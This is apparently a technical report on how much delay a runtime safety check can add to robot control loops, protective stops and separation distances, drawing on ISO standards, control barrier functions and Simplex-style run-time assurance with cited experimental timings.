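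A ten-millisecond delay is also longer than the time between commands for two robot arms with rates near the middle row. The FANUC arm in *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm* (2022) needs a new position command every 8 ms. The ABB arm in *Robotic Table Tennis* (2023) accepts commands 248 times a second, or about every 4 ms.

A ten-millisecond check can be fast enough for one layer of a robot's control system and too slow for another. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes Helix, a system with a large vision-language model that interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second and a small motion model that issues commands 200 times a second. The check would take 7–9% of the time between the large model's updates, but twice the time between the small model's commands. A designer could therefore check the large model's output in time, but not every command the small model derives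 from it.

A control loop that runs 50 times a second has 20 ms per cycle, so whether it can absorb a ten-millisecond delay depends on what else it has to do in that time. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) reports tests of a safety filter on a Franka arm. The filter changes a command as little as needed to keep the robot within safe limits. It adjusted joint velocities 50 to 100 times a second, and its two main computations took 2 and 3 ms on average. If they run one after the other, about 15 ms remains at the lower rate, enough for a ten-millisecond check on an average cycle. At the higher rate, only about 5 ms remains, which is too little for the check.

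Average times can be misleading here too. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a person remotely operates a humanoid whose control loop has a nominal period of 20 ms. The loop's existing work, including a safety filter, takes about 9 ms on average, so another blocking check of 10 ms would leave only about 1 ms for normal variation. Even without this check, the slowest cycle took 36.8 ms, and the loop exceeded its period 461 times across two test configurations. The added delay would make such overruns much more common.

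A motion model that sends ten targets a second leaves far more time for a check. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) describes a six-jointed xArm6 arm whose model takes a median of 94 ms to produce an action chunk of ten targets. The software requests each chunk 200 ms before the arm needs it, so about 106 ms remains for a check and any other work. Even a 23.1 ms check would fit on a typical call. Simpler speed and position limits below the motion model also apply to each target as it goes out.

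The control period also gives a rough estimate of the phase lag a check would add. A common rule of thumb, quoted by Cervin and colleagues, relates the period to the loop's bandwidth, which is roughly the highest frequency of change the loop can follow and is usually close to its crossover frequency. By this rule, a loop running at 50 cycles a second has a bandwidth of about 1.6 to 4.8 Hz, where a ten-millisecond delay adds 6° to 17° of lag. For a loop running at ten cycles a second, the same delay adds only 1° to 3°.

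At 1,000 cycles a second, the same rule gives a bandwidth of at least 32 Hz and a lag of at least 115°, which exceeds the phase margin calculated earlier for the 20 Hz loop. Many joint loops run faster than the rule requires, so a designer who knows the actual crossover should use it instead of the rule's estimate. For example, the 20 Hz loop would lose 72° of phase whether it ran 500 or 1,000 times a second.

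Even when a safety check fits within the control period and adds little lag, the robot keeps moving while the check runs. If the check triggers a stop, that delay adds to the robot's stopping distance.

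## How much extra distance does a delayed protective stop need?

A safety system triggers a protective stop automatically to protect people near a machine. The machine must come to rest before a person can reach it, so the time available depends on how far away the person is and can exceed one control period.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps of a protective stop for a Unitree G1, a humanoid that moves small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain guards the open side of the workspace and detects anyone who interrupts its beams.

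| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller evaluates it | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms |
| Robot's software receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

These steps take about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, and a ten-millisecond check would add less than 1% to that. The check would delay the stop command but would not slow the control loops that keep the robot balanced.

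A check delays the stop if it has to confirm that a camera has seen a person before the robot can stop. A check that only approves the robot's next task doesn't add to the stopping time, provided the light curtain can stop the robot without it.

### Converting time into distance

ISO 13855 is the international standard for how far light curtains, scanners and similar safeguards must be from a hazard. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula of the 2024 edition:

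**S = (K × T) + DDS + Z**

S is the separation distance, the minimum distance between the safeguard and the hazard. K is a person's approach speed, 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm. T is the overall response time. ISO's standard *Safety of machinery* (2024) measures T from when the sensor responds until the system has reduced the risk as intended, usually by stopping the machine. DDS is how far part of the body can get through or past the safeguard before it responds. Z covers other factors, such as measurement errors and weakening brakes.

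A runtime check in the stopping path increases the stopping time T, so a 10 ms delay adds 16 mm to the required separation distance for a walking person and 20 mm for a reaching hand.

The other terms can matter much more. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calculates the distance for an industrial robot with a sensor mounted above it. At walking speed and with a response time of 0.3 seconds, K × T is 480 mm. A sensor that reliably detects objects 55 mm across will miss at most a forearm and hand, which brings the total to 973 mm. A sensor that can only detect objects of 70 mm or more might miss a whole outstretched arm, which raises the total to 1,450 mm.

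A person takes almost 300 ms to walk the 477 mm difference. If ten more milliseconds of image processing allowed the sensor to detect the smaller objects, the robot would need less space despite the slower response.

The standard's approach speeds don't cover running, jumping or falling, and the standard applies only to the protection of people aged 14 and over. The designer of a household robot would have to assume a higher speed than the standard does, because a child running at 4 metres per second would cover 40 mm in ten milliseconds.

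### When the robot is also moving

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the people near a robot, and the robot slows down or stops to stay far enough away from them. The required distance then depends on the robot's motion as well. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, moved the formula from a separate technical specification into a mandatory annex. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) explains its terms, which add up as follows:

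**separation = vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ × Tᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z**

The person approaches at speed vₕ and the robot at speed vᵣ. Tᵣ is the reaction time before braking begins, Tₛ is the braking time, and Sₛ is the distance the robot covers while braking. C allows for the part of the body that may come closer before the sensor responds, and Z for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

A safety check lengthens Tᵣ, which appears twice in the formula because the person and the robot both keep moving until braking begins. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and an arm approaches at 1 metre per second, they close the gap at 2.6 metres per second, or 26 mm every ten milliseconds.

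| Situation | Closing speed | Extra distance for 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking towards a fixed hazard | 1.6 m/s | 16 mm |
| Hand reaching towards a fixed hazard | 2.0 m/s | 20 mm |
| Person and robot arm approaching each other | 2.6 m/s | 26 mm |
| Vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle | 30 m/s | 300 mm |

The vehicle's 0.3 metres is the largest figure in the table but a small part of its stopping distance. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 64 metres to stop, so the delay adds about 0.5%.

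These figures are for a machine that moves at a constant speed until it brakes. Pilz also gives a formula for machines that may still be accelerating when the sensor detects a person. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², the acceleration term adds another 4 mm when the control system's response time increases from 200 to 210 ms.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) compares a longer reaction time with other changes in a robot's condition. For the same walking person and approaching robot, the required separation is 1.90 metres when the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². Adding 60 ms to the reaction time increases the separation by 0.156 metres, while reducing the braking to 1.2 m/s² increases it by 0.70 metres. Less certain sensor readings add another 0.10 metres, bringing the total to about 2.86 metres. A robot two metres from the person would then be about 0.86 metres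 too close.

### Why the delay needs an upper limit

Designers already have to allow for delays much longer than ten milliseconds in certified equipment. As of November 2025, Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists a tolerance of 50 ms on the limit for an arm's stopping time and 40 mm on the limit for its stopping distance. The arm may also take up to 500 ms after an external signal to reach its reduced settings, which are stricter limits for use when people are near, and a person can walk 0.8 metres in that time.

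The designer has to allow for these tolerances first and then add the check's ten milliseconds, because the check can't use the tolerances as spare time.

The resulting distance is only safe if the check never takes longer than the time allowed for it. A designer who reserves 26 mm for a 10 ms check has enough space for AEGIS's median delay of 8.3 ms, which needs 22 mm at the same closing speed. That is not enough for its 99th-percentile delay of 23.1 ms, which needs 60 mm.

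Ordinary measurements could easily miss the slowest calls. Pilz explains that designers who measure T directly use the highest of ten results. If one call in a hundred is very slow, ten measurements have about a 10% chance of including one.

A timer can cap the delay by triggering the stop if no verdict arrives within ten milliseconds. Ding and colleagues use such a timer, called a watchdog, on the humanoid's wireless link. It triggers a stop after at most 192 ms without a valid message. They interrupted communication 12 times, for example by disconnecting an antenna or switching off the access point, and the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time.

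### When the robot has already made contact

Extra distance can compensate for a delay only if the robot stops before it reaches the person. Safety standards also allow some robots to touch people if the force stays below a limit for each part of the body. Some of these robots stop when they detect contact from changes in motor current. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, point out that this reaction is too slow to reduce the first peak in force significantly. It mainly helps limit the force that follows if the robot traps someone against a table or wall.

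A simple model of a collision shows how little time there is. Suppose part of a rigid arm, with an effective mass of 4 kg, hits a trapped hand at 0.5 metres per second. If the contact behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, then:

**peak force = speed × √(mass × stiffness)**

**time to peak = (π ÷ 2) × √(mass ÷ stiffness)**

The force peaks at 274 newtons after 11.5 ms, just below the 280-newton limit for the back of the hand that *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) takes from ISO 10218. At 10 ms, the force has reached 98% of its peak, so a 10 ms check that started at the moment of contact would finish too late to reduce the peak much, even if the arm could stop instantly.

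A faster check wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the check took only one millisecond, the arm would have to brake at almost 50 m/s² to stop before the force peaked, about 24 times as hard as in the example with 1.90 metres of separation. If the arm moved twice as fast, the force would still peak after 11.5 ms, but at 548 newtons.

The robot therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone. Thumm and colleagues propose a system that predicts where contact is possible and reduces the arm's kinetic energy below an injury threshold in advance. A fixed speed limit is simpler but less reliable. The final draft of the revised ISO 10218 treats contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, but Thumm and colleagues note that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at that speed. The rule also covers only blunt parts, so it doesn't apply to a robot holding a knife or a screwdriver.

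Soft covers can also reduce the peak force. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compares them to airbags, which spread an impact over a longer time. In the simple model, a cover that reduces the stiffness to a quarter halves the peak force and delays it from 11.5 to 23 ms.

A ten-millisecond check can still help limit the force if it runs before contact. The robot then has to start slowing down a little earlier, which again requires 26 mm of extra distance at the closing speed used above.

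### What the extra distance costs

A larger protective zone takes up more floor space. If the zone is a circle with a radius of 1.744 metres, extending the radius by 26 mm adds about 0.29 square metres, or 3%. More people will also enter the larger zone as they walk past, and each of them will stop the robot.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, tested how much output a smaller zone could recover. They used cameras to record people's movements in two working factory cells over several shifts. They then used software to replay those movements against different zone sizes, count the stops each size would have caused, and weigh those stops against the lower robot speed that a smaller zone requires.

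In one cell, this analysis reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. A safety engineer had to review any proposed change before it took effect. Output rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The reduction in distance was about 12 times the 26 mm needed for a ten-millisecond check, so the delay would probably reduce output by far less than 9%. The effect in a particular factory depends on how many people walk past the robot.

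Braking harder could avoid a larger zone, but not every robot can do it safely. Bajrami and colleagues explain that the load, motors and gears limit how hard a heavy arm can brake. Ding and colleagues write that a humanoid may fall if it stops too abruptly, and that if it has one foot in the air, it generally has to finish the step before stopping.

The other option is to run the robot more slowly. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for the highest speed at which a robot may approach a person:

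**maximum speed = √(vₕ² + (a × Tᵣ)² + 2a × (d − C)) − a × Tᵣ − vₕ**

Here, d is the current distance, a is the robot's braking deceleration and C is the minimum clearance. In their experiments, the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot brakes at 2.5 m/s², the clearance is 0.25 m and the reaction time is 150 ms. The table shows how the permitted speed changes if a check raises the reaction time to 160 ms.

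| Distance to the person | Maximum speed at 150 ms | Maximum speed at 160 ms | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.39 m/s | 1.6% |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.54 m/s | 3.8% |
| 0.6 m | 0.13 m/s | 0.11 m/s | 15% |
| 0.5 m | 0.01 m/s | must stop | 100% |

The delay slows the robot only slightly when the person is far away, but a robot that works close to people loses a larger share of its already low speed. If the robot cannot tell where people are, it loses this speed all the time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that factories typically set one constant speed that is safe for the worst possible collision, which lengthens every work cycle.

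How a robot predicts a person's movements can affect its output far more than ten milliseconds of delay does. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot arm repeating the same task for 15,000 seconds. When the arm followed the formula above, which assumes the person keeps walking towards it, it averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. A controller that also used the person's measured acceleration to predict the closest approach completed 994 laps, although it often strayed from the planned path.

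## Which safety checks are fast enough to run at every control step?

The simplest check compares each command with fixed limits on the position, speed and torque of every joint, and it is fast enough for a joint control loop that runs 1,000 times a second. A seven-jointed arm with an upper and a lower limit on each of these quantities needs 42 comparisons per cycle, whatever the arm is doing. A processor that performs 100 million simple operations a second finishes them in less than a microsecond.

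The remotely operated humanoid in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* has limits of this kind on its 14 arm joints. No joint may turn faster than 1.5 radians (86°) per second, and none may pass the end of its range before the next command arrives:

**highest speed = the smaller of 1.5 rad/s and (distance to the end of the range ÷ control period)**

With the robot's nominal control period of 20 ms, a joint 0.01 radians from the end of its range may turn at no more than 0.5 radians per second. But the remaining distance limits the joint's speed only in the last 0.03 radians (1.7°). A joint can therefore reach that point at full speed and then have to stop almost at once, which a heavy arm can't do.

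Fixed limits also don't adjust to the robot's surroundings. A speed of 0.5 metres per second may be harmless in open space but far too fast five centimetres from a window.

### Slowing down as the margin shrinks

A control barrier function addresses both problems by making the speed limit depend on how much room is left. The designer defines a safety margin, h, which is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. Near a fixed obstacle, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the smallest gap the designer will accept. The filter then requires that h never shrink faster than a fixed multiple of itself:

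**rate of change of h ≥ −α × h**

Suppose an arm is 0.30 metres from an obstacle and has to stay at least 0.10 metres away, so its margin h is 0.20 metres. If α is 2 per second, the arm may approach at no more than 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 metres per second. Once it has moved 0.10 metres closer, the limit is 0.20 metres per second. An arm that always moves at the limit halves its margin every 0.35 seconds but never reduces it to zero.

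α determines how late and how hard the robot brakes. An arm moving at the speed cap decelerates at α times its speed, which is 0.8 m/s² at the start of this example. With α at 5 per second, the arm could approach at 1 m/s from the same distance but would have to brake at 5 m/s².

The controller proposes a command, u₀, without considering the obstacle. The filter looks for the permitted command, u, that is closest to it:

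**minimise |u − u₀|², subject to: rate of change of h under u ≥ −α × h**

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a quadratic program. With a single constraint, no search is necessary, because the answer follows from a formula. Cai, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Control of a Hyper-redundant Robot via Adaptive Weighted Control Barrier Functions*, give a general version, which simplifies to this when all parts of the command count equally:

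**u = u₀ + (shortfall ÷ |a|²) × a**

Here, the vector a lists how strongly each part of the command increases h, and the shortfall is the amount by which the proposed command misses the condition. If the command meets the condition, the shortfall is zero and the command passes unchanged. If the controller in the example proposes 0.60 metres per second towards the obstacle and 0.30 sideways, the filter reduces the 0.60 to 0.40 and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

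Most robots must satisfy several constraints at once, such as avoiding two obstacles and keeping every joint under a speed limit. Correcting a command to satisfy one constraint can violate another, so the filter usually needs an iterative solver, and the number of iterations can vary.

There may also be no command that satisfies both the safety constraint and the actuator limits. For example, a car may have to brake at 4 m/s² to keep its distance from the car ahead when its brakes can only manage 3 m/s². Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, derived a test for whether a safety constraint and an actuator limit can conflict in this way, so a designer can look for such states in advance. A robot that reaches one anyway needs a fallback, such as a stopping manoeuvre that software has already checked.

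### Allowing for delay

The condition on h assumes that a command takes effect immediately. Suppose it takes effect 10 milliseconds after the measurement it is based on, perhaps because a camera image needs processing. In that time, an arm with a top speed of 1 metre per second could move 0.01 metres closer to the obstacle. The simplest remedy is to subtract 0.01 metres from h. At 0.30 metres from the obstacle, h becomes 0.19 metres and the cap falls from 0.40 to 0.38 metres per second.

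| Distance to the obstacle | Maximum approach speed without delay | Maximum approach speed with a 10 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.98 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 0.12 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| 0.11 m | 0.02 m/s | 0 |

The delay lowers the cap by α × top speed × delay, or 0.02 metres per second, at every distance. If the obstacle can move, the allowance also has to cover the obstacle's speed, as with the separation distances in the previous section.

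While the filter is limiting the speed, it also acts as a feedback loop, so a delay could in principle make it oscillate. In this simple model, the loop's crossover frequency is α ÷ 2π, which is 0.32 Hz in the example. A 10 ms delay adds only about 1° of phase lag at that frequency. The humanoid's filter allows h to shrink by up to 35% in each 20 ms step, which is equivalent to an α of about 17.5 per second. The same delay would add about 10° at its own crossover frequency.

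Even without a delay, a digital controller calculates a command at one instant and holds it until the next. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that meeting the condition only at those instants does not guarantee safety between them. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, prove that a large enough buffer closes this gap:

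**buffer ≥ slope of h × top speed × control period**

The slope is the most that h can change per metre of movement, which is 1 when h is a distance. For a top speed of 1 metre per second and a period of ten milliseconds, the buffer is again 10 mm. h can change by at most this amount within one period, so if h is at least as large as the buffer at the end of the period, it can't have been below zero during it. A robot that holds each command for ten milliseconds and also has a ten-millisecond delay should allow for both, which takes a 20 mm buffer at top speed.

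A buffer sized for the worst case can keep a robot out of places it could safely enter. Breeden and colleagues compared several ways of calculating the buffer for a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. One method limits how much the safety condition can change within a step. Its buffer was at least 0.54 units with 0.1-second steps and 0.054 units with 0.01-second steps. Another limits how sharply the rate of change of that condition can vary. Its buffer was 0.013 units with the longer steps, and making the steps ten times shorter reduced it a hundredfold. With 0.1-second steps, this method got the vehicle through a corridor 0.3 units wide, while the other methods made it stop.

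Software can also reduce the allowance for delay by using the commands it has already sent. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) describes a filter that stores commands that have not yet taken effect and uses them to simulate the robot's motion until the new command acts. The filter then applies its condition to the predicted state. An arm approaching at 0.40 metres per second will be 4 mm closer after ten milliseconds, so the allowance falls from 10 mm to 4 mm and the speed cap rises from 0.38 to about 0.39 metres per second.

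Singletary and colleagues tested their filters on a simulated Segway that had to stay within half a metre of a fixed point. An ordinary filter kept it within that distance when it ran 40 times a second, but the Segway left the permitted area when the filter ran 20 times a second or when its commands arrived 30 ms late. A filter that allowed for sampling and measurement errors kept the Segway inside the area.

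Prediction is only as good as the robot model and the delay estimate. Kiss and colleagues treat prediction errors as a disturbance and add an extra safety margin, which is largest near the boundary of the safe region and shrinks further inside. The margin guarantees safety only if the designer knows how large the errors can get. For example, if a filter were designed for *AEGIS*'s median delay of 8.3 ms but a verdict took 23.1 ms, the prediction would be 14.8 ms out of date, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel almost 15 mm in that time.

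### Moving the work offline

Distance alone is often a poor choice for h. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 0.20 metres ahead, the arm will hit it whatever the filter does. A correct h must therefore account for the robot's speed, direction and braking ability. Calculating one can take hours, so engineers do as much of it as possible before the robot starts.

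Reachability analysis determines, for every combination of positions and speeds, whether the robot can still avoid a collision. The standard method stores the answers on a grid. With 100 grid points for each position or speed, a robot described by four of these quantities needs 100 million entries, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Six quantities need 4 terabytes, and a seven-jointed arm has 14 quantities, a position and a speed for each joint. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So et al., 2025) puts the limit for grid methods at fewer than five quantities.

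A precomputed safe set takes less memory because it stores only the outline of the safe region. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of states from which some permitted command always keeps the machine inside the set. It defines a function h that is 1 at the machine's resting point and 0 at the set's boundary, then limits how far h may fall in each step.

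For a chain of five inverted pendulums, described by ten quantities, one method calculated a slightly smaller approximation of the safe set in about one second. A classical method for calculating the full safe set had not finished after 24 hours. The faster method's main limitation is that it only covers machines whose motion follows linear equations and whose limits form a convex shape, one without dents or holes.

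Engineers can also solve the filter's optimisation problem in advance. For these linear machines, the possible states and proposed commands divide into regions, and within each region a fixed linear formula gives the best permitted command. The controller only has to find the right region and apply its formula. The number of regions can grow steeply as the designer adds quantities and constraints, so memory becomes the limiting factor. Engineers have to recalculate the regions if the machine's limits change.

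A neural network can approximate safety calculations that are too large to store. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), networks learn from reachability solutions and then produce a safety margin for whatever obstacles the robot detects. The network supplies only a correction, which can never be negative:

**h = distance to the obstacle − correction for the robot's motion**

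The filter will never treat the inside of a detected obstacle as safe, however wrong the network is. But if the correction is too small, the filter may still let the robot approach too fast to stop. Four of Derajić's five methods rely on grid calculations for their training data, which restricts them to simple robot models. The fifth searches over sequences of extreme commands instead and works for systems described by up to 13 quantities.

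Learned approximations are sometimes only slightly faster than the exact filter. In one of Wabersich and colleagues' simulations, a car travelling at 30 km/h had to stay within 0.3 metres of its path. The exact filter took 5.95 ms per step and the learned version took 5.47 ms. The learned version was this slow because it had to evaluate 128 possible steering commands. Its main advantage is that its timing is easier to predict, since it does the same amount of work in every step. However, its guarantee is weaker, because the car may leave the safe set by an amount that depends on the network's error.

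Knoedler and colleagues instead calculate h while the robot is moving. Their software simulates the next five seconds under 64 different patterns of disturbance and derives h from the worst result. The method needs no retraining when the robot or its limits change. In a test on a laptop controlling a small quadcopter, the software ran 100 times a second, so it had ten milliseconds for each update.

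In six test flights past an obstacle, the quadcopter never collided when using this filter, but it collided every time when using a version that assumed a perfect model. The filter protects only against disturbances included in its simulations, and only for as far ahead as they run. In tests on a simulated Segway, looking ten seconds ahead kept it safe, but looking five seconds ahead did not.

### How long the filters take in practice

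Computing times vary widely across three filters on physical machines. The motor's maximum, in the first row, is a calculated worst case, and the other maxima are measurements.

| Machine and task | Control period | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | 0.15 ms | 0.0145–0.0237 ms | 0.02804 ms |
| Many-jointed robot, following a circle | 40 ms | 0.53–0.58 ms | not reported |
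| Many-jointed robot, cleaning between barriers | 40 ms | 10.3 ms | not reported |
| Humanoid, solver only | 20 ms | about 0.5 ms | 2.49 ms |
| Humanoid, complete filter | 20 ms | 5.5–5.7 ms | 22.2 ms |
| Humanoid, whole control loop | 20 ms | about 9 ms | 36.8 ms |

Wabersich and colleagues tested the motor at 1,000 revolutions per minute with a dSPACE 1007, a computer for developing control systems. They solved the optimisation in advance and stored the answer as 127 regions. Even if the controller has to search all of them, it finishes in 28.04 microseconds, leaving almost 122 microseconds of the 150-microsecond control period for reading sensors and driving the motor. A ten-millisecond check would take 67 control periods. The filter is this fast partly because the motor's state consists of only two electric currents, which keeps the problem small.

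Cai and colleagues' robot has ten motors and five segments that extend and bend. A Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost computer, runs its control loop 25 times a second. The filter corrects the command for one constraint at a time. Each correction can break an earlier constraint, so the filter repeats the whole sequence a fixed number of times.

Ten sweeps were enough for the robot to follow a circle. For cleaning a narrow space modelled on the gap between rows of lecture-hall seats, the researchers used 500 sweeps, which raised the average time from roughly half a millisecond to 10.3 ms. That fits within the 40 ms period but would be too slow for a loop running 100 times a second. The robot cleaned 84.6% of the area without touching the barriers. Two people steering it with a joystick cleaned 78.9% and 83.2%, and both hit the barriers.

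Tests on the humanoid, a Unitree G1, reported in November 2026, show why the solver's speed can be misleading. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset used the robot's arm to operate one of two neighbouring wall switches, while the filter kept the tool at least 5 cm from the other. The filter had to satisfy 76 constraints in every cycle: 48 for the surrounding objects and 28 for the positions and speeds of the joints.

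The filter rarely needed the solver. In 71.4% of the cycles that produced a usable command, the operator's command already met every constraint. In most of the others, the filter could reuse the active constraints from the previous solution or trim the command to the joint limits. It sent the remaining problems to a background solver, which ran only 180 times, and the control loop never waited for the answer.

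Yet the loop still had the hundreds of overruns mentioned earlier, and even an instantaneous solver would not have prevented them. The complete filter took more than ten times the solver's average time, because it also calculates the positions of the arm and tool, measures their distances from each object and rechecks the command at the pose it would produce. The rest of the control software took another 3 to 4 ms on average. An engineer trying to speed up such a robot should therefore time the whole loop before replacing the solver.

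The surrounding software also caused the longest interruption. On one attempt, the tool moved past the edge of the box that represented the protected switch, and the geometry calculation could no longer find a valid direction between them. The filter held the arm still, so the same calculation kept failing for 61 seconds, until the operator sent the arm back to its starting position.

### What the filters cannot check

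A filter can only protect objects that are in the robot's model of its surroundings. The humanoid builds its model of the switches and walls with its head camera before the operator takes control, and does not update it afterwards. If a person then reached towards the switch, the filter would not slow the arm. In a simulation with a panel of push-buttons, rotating the panel by 5° without updating the model made the robot miss its button.

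The robot also has to move as the filter expects. On the humanoid, the measured position of the tool crossed the 5 cm boundary by less than 1 mm because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands. Cai and colleagues' robot was supposed to stay 20 mm away from two obstacles as it followed a circle between them, but it crossed that boundary by an estimated 40.8 mm. The simulated robot had stayed close to the boundary, but friction and bending made the real one move differently. Relying less on the segments near the base, where friction was greatest, halved the overshoot to 20.4 mm.

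Within these limits, geometric rules can be specific. In another simulation, the humanoid had to press a button with its index finger. Without a filter, it completed five of nine attempts without touching anything it shouldn't. A filter that allowed any part of the hand to touch the target raised this to six, but the middle finger still hit the guard around the button. All nine attempts succeeded when the filter allowed only the tip of the index finger to make contact and also controlled the direction of the press.

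None of these rules checks whether the robot should press that button. On the physical humanoid, the operator chooses the target switch, and the filter removes it from the list of protected objects so that the tool can reach it. If the operator chooses the wrong switch, the filter will let the tool reach that switch and keep the tool away from the right one. Electrical utilities guard against such mistakes with written procedures. One such procedure requires the worker to check the device's nameplate and location, and the order of the steps, before operating it.

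## How can a robot move safely while a check is still running?

A robot can keep moving during a check if its current movement has already passed one. If the control loop waits for every verdict, each check has to finish within the control period. Two methods avoid that wait. One gives the robot a fallback manoeuvre that software has already verified as safe, which the robot executes if no new verdict arrives in time. The other checks the next short stretch of movement while the robot is still carrying out the previous one.

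### A trusted controller in reserve

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used design called the Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, does the machine's ordinary work. A trusted controller does something much simpler, such as braking, and engineers prove in advance from which states it can keep the machine safe. A switch passes on the untrusted controller's commands as long as the trusted controller could still take over in time.

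The switch must act while the machine still has room to stop, so it calculates where a proposed command would take the machine by the end of the decision period. It accepts the command only if the trusted controller could recover from there.

For an arm moving towards an obstacle, this gives a minimum distance at the moment of decision:

**required distance = v × T + ½ × a × T² + (v + a × T)² ÷ (2 × b)**

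Here, v is the arm's speed, T the decision period, a the acceleration the untrusted controller commands, and b the deceleration when the trusted controller brakes. The first two terms are the distance the arm covers during the period. The last is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then.

If the arm moves at 1 metre per second and both a and b are 2 m/s², the required distance is 0.270 metres with a decision period of 10 ms and 0.291 metres with 20 ms. The switch therefore intervenes about 21 mm earlier with the longer period.

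The switch can be very fast if engineers do most of the calculation beforehand. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built one for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. Before the robot set off, they calculated the positions and headings from which each of several trusted steering controllers could bring it back, with separate results for gentle and sharp bends. As the robot drives, the switch estimates the bend ahead, predicts the robot's next state and looks up whether any trusted controller could bring it back from there.

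The switch took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which is less than 10% of the robot's control period. But it would sometimes miss the deadline of a joint loop that runs every millisecond.

The prediction also depends on how well the robot matches its model. In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety proof, predicting one step ahead was enough. Jäger and colleagues then used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the switch had to predict when the robot matched the model less closely.

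### Checking the fallback while the machine moves

Proving in advance that a trusted controller works is difficult for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each fallback as the machine produces it. Neither controller has to be reliable. Only the checker does. Each decision has four steps:

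1. The main controller proposes the next command.
2. A backup controller adds a sequence of commands that should bring the machine to safety afterwards.
3. The checker simulates the whole sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout, and could safely repeat the last command forever, the checker stores this sequence in place of the old one.
4. The machine executes the first command in the stored sequence and deletes it from the store.

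If the checker finds the new sequence unsafe or runs out of time, the old sequence stays in the store and the machine executes the next command in it.

In one simulation, seven robots started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side, with a new decision every 0.3 seconds. At the eleventh step, the backup controller proposed paths that would have made two robots collide. The checker rejected the proposal, and the robots avoided the collision by following the stored sequence. In a harder test with 12 robots, the checker fell back on a stored sequence ten times. All 12 reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

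Checking the seven robots' plan took about 1.5 ms on a laptop when their measured positions and speeds were uncertain, and about 2 ms when outside disturbances could push them off course. Both times are less than 1% of the 0.3-second period.

Mehmood and colleagues also simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, using neural networks designed to prevent collisions between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other. When the checker enforced a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pair stayed 1,602 feet apart. The checker could also make the system less cautious. The networks alone kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, but adding the checker let them fly straighter paths and come within 1,600 feet of each other.

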